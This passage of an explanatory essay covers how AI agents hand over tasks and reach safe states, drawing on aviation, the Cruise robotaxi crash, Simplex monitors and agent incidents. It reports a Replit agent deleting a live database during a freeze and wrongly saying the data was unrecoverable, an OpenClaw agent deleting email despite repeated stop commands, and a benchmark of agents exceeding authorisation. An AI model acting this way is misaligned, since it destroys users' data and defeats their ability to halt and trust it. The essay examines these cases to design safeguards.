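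| About 1 minute | All the speed displays agree again. |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 263 seconds | The recording ends. |

The original fault cleared within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling, and nobody survived. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

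The flight computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew got no message saying so. They were told only of the consequences: the autopilot and automatic thrust were off, and the controls had switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The screen that lists faults showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the main danger was flying too fast. Messages replaced one another quickly, and another alarm sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

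Both copilots recognised a problem with the airspeed within about ten seconds. They had practised the procedure for unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, in a scenario without fault messages, but they did not connect it with the problem. Neither ever mentioned the stall warning. The copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. He kept raising the nose, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. It left its flight envelope in less than a minute.

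The design of the stall warning then added to the confusion. The computers rejected the measurements it relied on whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning went silent deep in the stall. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it made the measurements valid again and set off the warning, which stopped if the pilots made the mistake of raising the nose.

The captain returned to the cockpit after about ten minutes away. The copilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". The aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, so he could not tell from the altimeter that it had climbed and then fallen. BEA concludes that he needed to ask what had happened, but the urgency prevented it. He did not identify the stall either. This second handover failed for the reason Bainbridge gives: he had no time to learn the aircraft's state before he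 had to act.

### Could a better handover have saved the flight?

The autopilot disconnected about a second after the first disturbance in the speed readings, so it could hardly have handed over earlier. On China Airlines Flight 006, by contrast, the autopilot's corrections masked the trouble until it ran out of roll control, a pattern called decompensation.

The captain reached the cockpit 52 seconds after the first call. If the copilot had called him as soon as the autopilot disconnected, he would have arrived about six seconds after the continuous stall warning began, when lowering the nose could still have saved the aircraft. But he would have had to diagnose the stall almost at once. Postponing his rest by about fifteen minutes, which BEA estimates was long enough to cross the storm zone, would have helped more.

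A clearer message could also have saved time. A message such as "Airspeeds disagree. Hold the nose and thrust steady" would have given the crew what the computers had already detected, and the second copilot could have watched the flight path instead of the fault list. At first the crew had to do little to keep the aircraft level, because the remaining control mode practically maintained level flight unless turbulence was strong. They did need to correct the roll by hand and add some thrust.

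Poorly worded messages can't fully explain the crew's response, though. The first copilot pulled the nose up within seconds, before anyone could have read a message. Both copilots also worked out by themselves that they had lost their airspeed readings, but still did not apply the procedure. In earlier cases of lost airspeed at cruising altitude, crews generally didn't use the emergency manoeuvre either, yet their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths, even though those crews presumably saw similar messages. The three pilots had over 20,000 flying hours between them, but neither copilot had trained in flying manually at high altitude, and no message could have made up for that.

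A better message would probably have improved the odds, mainly by freeing the second copilot to notice the climb. Training would have mattered at least as much.

### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

The pilots had to work without the automation's help, but people who take over from an AI agent will often have its diagnosis in front of them, and that diagnosis may be wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested how nurses cope with this and describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

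The participants, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants saw the patient's data in one of four forms: without AI help, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

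Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss can exceed 100% because the baseline is how well participants told emergencies from other cases without AI. If, without AI, they rate emergencies 3 points higher than other cases, a 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points, a 100% loss removes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, so that they worry slightly more about the patients who are not emergencies.

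Nurses without AI easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but a misleading prediction led nurses to get those cases wrong. Annotations made little difference when a prediction was present, even when the data they highlighted contradicted it. Rayo says that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away" in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

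These results are for the extremes, so they don't imply that the tool does harm on average. At the midpoints of the two ranges (a 60% gain and a 108% loss), the AI would help on average unless it was badly misleading in more than about 36% of cases. But a good average can still include missed emergencies, which matter far more than slightly better ratings of stable patients. Nearly all the participants were students, although the analysis adjusted for clinical experience, and they judged records without being able to examine a patient. The researchers also promote the testing method they used, so a replication by another group would be useful.

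The study is strong evidence against assuming that people will catch an AI's errors in cases they would have judged correctly alone. The earlier rule for when to ask compares the agent's chance of error with the helper's, so a company should measure the helper's error rate with the agent's suggestion on the screen, and report separately the cases where that suggestion is wrong. A supervisor who gets 1% of refunds wrong when working alone might get far more wrong after reading a confident but mistaken explanation.

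An agent that hands over a task has signalled that it is stuck, which the nurses' tool in the experiment did not do. This signal may make people more sceptical of the agent's diagnosis.

### Agents on call

Companies that run online services keep engineers on call to respond at any hour when something breaks. In August 2026, two bloggers disagreed about giving this job to AI agents.

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) wants agents to investigate every alert, fix what they can and page an engineer only for a novel problem, with the evidence already assembled. Many alerts only need someone to check some charts and decide that nothing is wrong. Tane's best argument is that agents could follow up warnings that companies now ignore. Companies set alarm thresholds high because engineers' attention is scarce, but agents could run thousands of checks and investigate a 3% rise in response times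 before it became an outage. Agents also write most new code, so services change faster than people can investigate the resulting faults.

Tane is building a company on this idea, but some practical experience supports it. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that has spent several months as first responder to failures in the systems that build and test the company's software. The agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Its fixes are most often code changes that an engineer reviews before they take effect, so this experience supports using agents as first investigators more than letting them make repairs alone. Anthropic also sells the product it describes.

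Hochstein (2026) replied to Tane's post a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents but worries about those they try to fix and can't. By the time an engineer joins, the agents may have made several failed repairs, so the engineer has to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything they changed. The engineer may even have to fight agents that keep making changes.

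Hochstein thinks better models may not solve this, because more capable behaviour can be harder to predict. Engineers know roughly what a colleague would try. Hochstein contrasts this with a recent security incident in which OpenAI's agents pursued their goals in ways a human colleague would not.

Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when a problem is beyond them, and the evidence on novelty and confidence gives reason to doubt that they can. But a few very strange incidents would not by themselves make the plan bad. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year and its engineers resolve each in an hour. If agents resolve 950 of them in six minutes each and make the other 50 worse, total downtime still falls as long as those 50 average less than about 18 hours. Hochstein could reasonably answer that one outage lasting weeks can do more damage than the same downtime spread over a year.

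If the agents can only propose repairs for a person to approve, most of Hochstein's scenario can't happen, though tired reviewers may approve bad repairs. Agents that act without approval need limits. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the limits Google uses: caps on how often an agent can act, automatic cut-offs for runaway loops, a trial mode that predicts an action's effects, and a requirement that people can interrupt any action. These would make it much easier to stop an agent that was getting in an engineer's way.

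It would also help if an agent had to undo each failed repair, where possible, before trying another, and had to page an engineer after one or two failures. If it leaves five failed repairs in place, the engineer has 32 possible combinations of changes to consider.

The Google engineers reject Bainbridge's advice about practice, calling it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to design safeguards instead. But at the second-highest of their five levels of autonomy, agents act alone only in well-defined situations, and people still need manual skills to handle the novel ones. Letting those skills fade makes sense only once agents can handle novel incidents reliably. Until then, Bainbridge's case for regular practice seems stronger.

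### What a handover message should contain

Bainbridge cites a list of four kinds of advice that a computer can give an operator: the underlying causes, their relative importance, the actions available and how to carry them out. An operator in a control room could read the current state from the instruments. Someone taking over from a software agent also needs to learn that state, along with whatever the agent has already changed. The failures in this section suggest six items:

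| Item | Problem it addresses | Example from a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | Both pilots of Flight 447 moved the controls at once | "I have stopped and will change nothing more on this booking." |
| Time left | The captain had too little time to ask questions | "The seat I am holding expires at 2:30 pm." |
| State | Familiar altitude hid how much had changed | "The traveller has no ticket. All later Friday flights are full." |
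| Actions taken | "Tried everything" didn't identify a single action | "I cancelled the Friday morning ticket at 2:05 pm. This can't be undone." |
| Reason for stopping | The cockpit displayed consequences but not the cause | "The only seat is on Saturday, and the traveller hasn't agreed to change days." |
| Reversible options | The crew lacked a safe action to take while they worked out the fault | "You can extend the hold by an hour free of charge." |

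A handover message should first state who has control and how much time is left, because the person taking over may have to act before reading the rest. It shouldn't include everything the agent knows, because a long list of faults can distract from the problem itself, as it did on Air France Flight 447. The message can link to the full log.

The results from the nurses suggest that the agent should separate its observations from its diagnosis. If it opens with a guess, such as "The airline has probably cancelled a flight," the supervisor may interpret everything else to fit it. The agent should first give observations the supervisor can check, such as "All later Friday flights are full," then give its guess, label it as uncertain and state what would disprove it. In an urgent case with high stakes, the supervisor could record a first judgement before seeing the agent's, although the nurse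 study did not test this precaution and it would take extra time.

An agent also can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. If it cancelled the wrong passenger's ticket without noticing, it would report the cancellation as a routine step. Including the booking number and the traveller's original request in the message would give the supervisor a chance to spot the mismatch. According to Ohio State University, Morey and colleagues propose a similar principle, that a machine should reveal where it is out of step with the world even when it doesn't know that it is.

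There is little evidence on whether such messages work. Anthropic's on-call agent writes situation reports during incidents, and daily and weekly summaries that let one engineer continue where another stopped. The team had to revise the format of its status reports several times before they were readable. But Anthropic did not compare incidents with and without these messages, so we can't tell from its account how much they help. The nurse study varied the explanations that people received and found that the explanations had little effect beside a prominent prediction, but nobody in it took over a running task.

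A direct test with software agents would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could break a test service, let an agent try and fail to repair it, and then pass the incident to engineers with either the raw log, a free-form summary, or a message containing these six items. They would measure how long the engineers took to find the fault and how often they made it worse. The agent's diagnosis should be wrong in some incidents, because a persuasive message could speed up the easy handovers but slow down the dangerous ones.

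## Safe states: what the agent does once it has stopped

A handover message can tell a supervisor that the traveller has no ticket, but what the supervisor can still do about it depends mostly on the state in which the agent stopped. A safe state is one in which the agent can stop without causing further harm. The booking agent is in a safe state until it cancels the old ticket, and again once the traveller has a new one. Stopping between those points causes harm because the remaining seats can sell while the agent does nothing.

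### Stopping or carrying on

Some systems fail safe, meaning they stop when something breaks. A lift, for example, can clamp its brakes and wait for an engineer. Others have to fail operational, meaning they keep running with reduced function, as an aircraft does when it loses an engine and flies on the others. Many systems need both, depending on the situation. A car can stop safely in a car park, but has to keep moving if it is on a level crossing.

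The nearest term in driving is "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, which defines the industry's levels of automation, uses it for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At levels 4 and 5, the car has to reach it without a human driver. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in a British vocabulary of automated driving, explains that the right condition depends on the setting and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately.

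*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition," as J3016 defines it, need not carry minimal risk in any objective sense, and that J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard.

It is also unclear whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic counts as a safe state. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes distinguishing the attainable condition, which is the best the driving system can manage with whatever still works, from the expected condition, which is the best a working system could manage in the same vehicle and surroundings. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions are a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, a stop in the lane may be all the car can attain, but the expected condition is still the shoulder, so the driving system has failed. If the standard were only what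 the car could still attain, any car that can stop at all would meet it.

The same test applies to software. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's ticket, finds the later flights full and alerts a supervisor. This may be the best state still attainable, even though the traveller was expected to end up with a ticket.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and Koopman combined their two reports into one timeline:

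| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 seconds | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead. |
| 0 seconds | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies this as a side impact. |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 seconds | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote assistants connect and see the taxi already moving. |
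| 5.8 seconds | The software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the taxi. |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet further on, with a tyre on her leg. |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact.

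After its first stop, the taxi was briefly in what looked like a safe state, but then it moved again. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. A side impact led to a pull-over, while a frontal one would have led to an emergency stop. A mapping error also contributed, because the software didn't recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane and tried to reach it.

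Pulling over is a sensible response to most collisions, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis made designers more eager to clear the road. But the car needed to know where everyone was, both to choose this fallback and to carry it out safely. Its software had just lost track of the person it hit, even though a wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

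A much cruder mechanism ended the dragging. The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, but one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. According to Luu's notes summarizing the Quinn Emanuel report, the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor. It responded by slowing the car to a stop, which didn't require a correct diagnosis.

Choosing a fallback therefore takes competence, and an agent at its limits may not have enough. The default should be whichever fallback requires the least understanding of the situation. Koopman recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision. In this case the assistants connected about three seconds after the taxi first stopped, so the wait would have been very short. It would be longer if the assistants were as overloaded as Waymo's were during the San Francisco blackout, but collisions are rare enough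 that requests for help after them would seldom cause a queue by themselves.

Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the software and changed it so that the taxi would have remained stopped. Cruise estimated that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of a crash that early is about 5% if the rate is one per 100 million miles, and about 39% if it is one per 10 million. One crash can't establish the rate, but it makes the lower rate less plausible.

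### The Simplex architecture

One way to avoid relying on a struggling system's judgement is to give the fallback to a separate, simpler program. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It works as follows:

1. Engineers write a simple controller and prove which states it can recover from. Those states form the recovery region, R.
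2. A complex controller, which nobody has verified, does the ordinary work and proposes a command in each cycle.
3. Before the command takes effect, a monitor calculates every state that the system could be in by the next cycle.
4. If all of those states are in R, the command goes ahead. If any is outside R, the simple controller takes over.
5. Once the system is well inside R again, the monitor can return control to the complex controller.

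In symbols, the monitor allows command *u* in state *x* only if:

Reach(*x*, *u*) ⊆ R

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall, and the simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 10 metres to stop from that speed. But if the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, then by the next check the car could be 1.0 metre closer and moving at 10.2 metres per second, and it would need 10.4 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the wall is still at least 11.4 metres away. If it waited until the car was 10 metres away, the car might not stop in time.

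Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a backup based on control laws from the older 747.

Simplex has a large advantage over methods that rely on confidence or novelty, because the monitor doesn't need to estimate whether the complex controller is right. It treats a confident mistake the same as a hesitant one if both would take the system out of the recovery region. The drawback is some lost performance. The car in the example can't go closer than 11.4 metres at that speed, even when the complex controller would have handled a shorter distance perfectly.

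The design depends on knowing the current state and what can happen within one cycle. In the Cruise crash, a monitor that used the taxi's own perception would have approved the pull-over, because the software did not register a person under the car. A useful monitor would have needed a separate sensor beneath the car, or a rule that kept the car still whenever it had hit something it could no longer locate.

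### What could take over from a software agent?

Software agents have nothing equivalent to a braking distance, and nobody has a complete model of what a shell command or a web form can do. For a narrow task, though, something close to Simplex is feasible. The simple controller for the booking agent could be a short script that can only release a held seat, cancel a booking made within the last 24 hours, and alert the supervisor. The recovery region would be every state in which the traveller has a valid ticket and the script can get a refund for any extra one. The monitor would then mainly have to stop the agent from cancelling the traveller's only ticket.

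This rule would have prevented the stranding in the running example, however confident the agent was. But it protects only against harms that someone thought to include when defining the region. If an agent books the wrong day and then cancels the old ticket, the traveller has a ticket throughout, so the monitor would allow both steps.

An agent with general tools needs a more general fallback. A second language model could act as the monitor, as one does in Claude Code, but it has not been verified any more than the first. A person has better judgement about unusual cases but may be slow, tired or busy.

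The most promising candidate is a program that restores a saved copy of everything the agent can change. It is small, it works the same way whatever the agent did, and engineers can test it in advance. It is hard to make sure the saved copy covers everything. Restoring a disk doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment, so designers have to confine the agent to a separate copy of the real system and put a narrow gate between the two. The agent can use any tool inside that copy, and careful checking happens only at the gate.

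### Keeping a safe state within reach

Most software agents don't work inside a perfect copy, so designers combine several weaker methods.

**Checking before committing.** The agent repeats its important checks just before a step it can't undo. Suppose the last seat on the later flight has a 3% chance of selling in any given minute. If the agent last checked ten minutes before cancelling the old ticket, there is a 26% chance that the seat is gone. Checking again five seconds before cancelling cuts that to about 0.25%, though only a hold on the seat removes the risk.

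**Read-only modes.** The agent can search and plan, but the software rejects any call that changes something. The booking agent could work in this mode until the traveller approves a plan. Permissions have to enforce the limit, because agents don't reliably obey limits given only in words. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents built on four recent models exceeded the user's authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The benchmark's designers chose situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But agents that were better at completing the tasks overstepped just as often, so more capable models probably won't fix the problem on their own.

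A database **transaction** groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. For the traveller, the airline's one-step swap of an ordinary economy ticket works the same way. A basic economy ticket can't be swapped, so the agent has to make two separate changes and can be interrupted between them.

**Compensating actions.** When a transaction isn't available, designers can pair each step with another that reverses its effects. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called such a sequence a saga in 1987. If a step fails, the program runs the reversing actions for the completed steps in the opposite order. A step with no reversing action should come after all those that have one, and anything that follows it should be safe to retry until it works. For the traveller, that means booking the new seat first, cancelling the old ticket second and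 emailing the confirmation last. The order determines what an interruption leaves behind:

| The agent stops after | Cancel, search, book | Search, book, cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | No ticket | Old ticket |
| Step 2 | No ticket | Both tickets |
| Step 3 | New ticket | New ticket |

In the better order, the traveller pays for the second ticket before getting a refund for the first, so they are briefly out of pocket.

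**Checkpoints.** The agent's software saves the state at intervals so that someone can return to it. A checkpoint should include the agent's memory as well as its files. Otherwise the agent might continue from a restored database while its memory still includes changes that have been undone. Neon, a database company that worked with the coding platform Replit, describes a preview that loads the database, the code and the agent's memory from the same moment. For the booking agent, a checkpoint can restore the company's own records but not the airline's, and the seat may have gone to someone else.

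Safe states can also expire. The traveller bought the old ticket last night and has only 24 hours to cancel it. Stopping with both tickets is harmless in the morning, but by the next day it could leave the traveller paying for both. An agent that stops in such a state should report the deadline, and a script should cancel the newer ticket if nobody replies in time.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. SaaStr, the company Lemkin founded, says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

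80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reports that the agent later wrote that it had run a database command because it "panicked" when it saw an empty database. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, since the model generates it afterwards, like any other text. The platform's design explains more, because Replit then used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. A command that would have been routine on test data therefore destroyed real records.

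The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. He tried the rollback feature anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the false statement deception, but a simpler explanation, also in its post, is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. The Stack noted that this documentation already described a rollback that included database changes.

Separate databases would have been the most important safeguard. A freeze given as an instruction works only if the agent obeys it, whereas an agent without write access to live data can't delete that data. The checkpoint was the next best protection, but it nearly went unused because Lemkin relied mainly on the agent that had caused the damage for advice about it. A platform should show people how to recover their data in a place where the agent can't contradict the instructions.

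Replit has since adopted this separation. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it only through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data, offers to test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. This is close to the narrow gate described above, and like other gates that rely on a person, it can fail when that person makes a mistake. For example, a user who fails to confirm that a column was renamed will lose the data in it.

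Recovery also has a time limit. Replit's *Data recovery* lists 7 days of history for a live database on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans, so someone has to notice the damage within that time to undo it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described an agent that would not stop. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent began deleting messages.

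Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes the screenshot. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, with a comment in one command about clearing "everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the computer hosting it. She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on that computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

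Yue attributes the deletions to compaction, in which the software summarizes a long conversation to fit the model's limited context. The large inbox triggered it, and the summary apparently left out her instruction. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. When she asked later, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but that reply is no better as evidence than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

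Whatever the cause, a read-only connection to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions. Permissions are set outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove them. Yue could have allowed deletion after reading the suggestions.

A working stop command would have limited the damage. It too has to operate outside the model, because a message can't interrupt the agent's current run if it waits in the conversation until that run ends. OpenClaw's documentation now lists phrases that abort a task when a user sends them as a separate message, and all three of Yue's commands are on the list. "Stop deleting my email" isn't. A large button would be better, because in an emergency a user may type a phrase that isn't listed.

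The harm was probably partly reversible, since the agent's comments mention moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days. Stopping at any point would also have been safe, because each deletion was independent of the others. Killing every process is a much worse remedy when an agent has cancelled one booking and not yet made the next. A stop button for that agent should halt the model immediately and then run the short script that puts the traveller's tickets in order.

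### Withdrawing before the storm

A safe state is easiest to reach before trouble starts. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco from 4 am on November 23, 2026, ahead of a series of storms. The week before, its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding. In the 2025 blackout, by contrast, Waymo suspended service only after its cars had begun to block streets.

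If the company withdraws its cars early, based on a weather forecast, they can drive to the depot while the streets are still dry, so they don't have to recognise deep water or choose where to stop on a flooded road. Chow's rule for abstaining also applies to a whole fleet. If a day of stranded cars would do 20 times as much harm as a day without service, the company should withdraw the fleet whenever the chance of cars being stranded that day is above 5%.

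Nobody can know how the cars would have coped with the storms, so the suspension can't count as a proven success. It also deprived people of transport in bad weather for an indefinite period. And the method works only for hazards that people can foresee, unlike a fire at a substation. Software companies can foresee some hazards. For example, an airline might announce that it will replace its booking system on Sunday night. Its booking agents should then finish or undo every half-completed exchange by Sunday evening and start no new ones until somebody has tested the agents on the new system.

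### Standards and law

Current rules mostly require a safe fallback but let the developer choose it. In driving, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2023), the draft of a standard published in 2024, sets minimum requirements for the manoeuvres that bring a car to a minimal risk condition. Its first part covers the simplest ones, stopping straight ahead and stopping within the lane. Draft UN guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, is looser. It expects the car to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, but doesn't specify how. Neither approach would by itself have prevented the Cruise dragging, since the taxi was attempting an accepted type of manoeuvre in the wrong circumstances.

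IEEE 7009, published in 2024, is a broader, voluntary standard for the fail-safe design of all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It includes procedures for measuring and testing how well a system can fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A graded scale suits software agents better than a pass mark because some agents can only read data, while others can move money.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. Developers may, but don't have to, achieve this through redundancy, such as "backup or fail-safe plans". Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people in charge must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that stops it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state, so it is unclear whether a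 button that halts an agent halfway through a ticket exchange would comply.

These duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, they won't cover most of the cases in this section. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, and an agent that books flights, writes code or sorts email isn't normally high-risk under the Act. Whether those agents can still reach a safe state will depend mainly on the companies that build them and the permissions that users grant.
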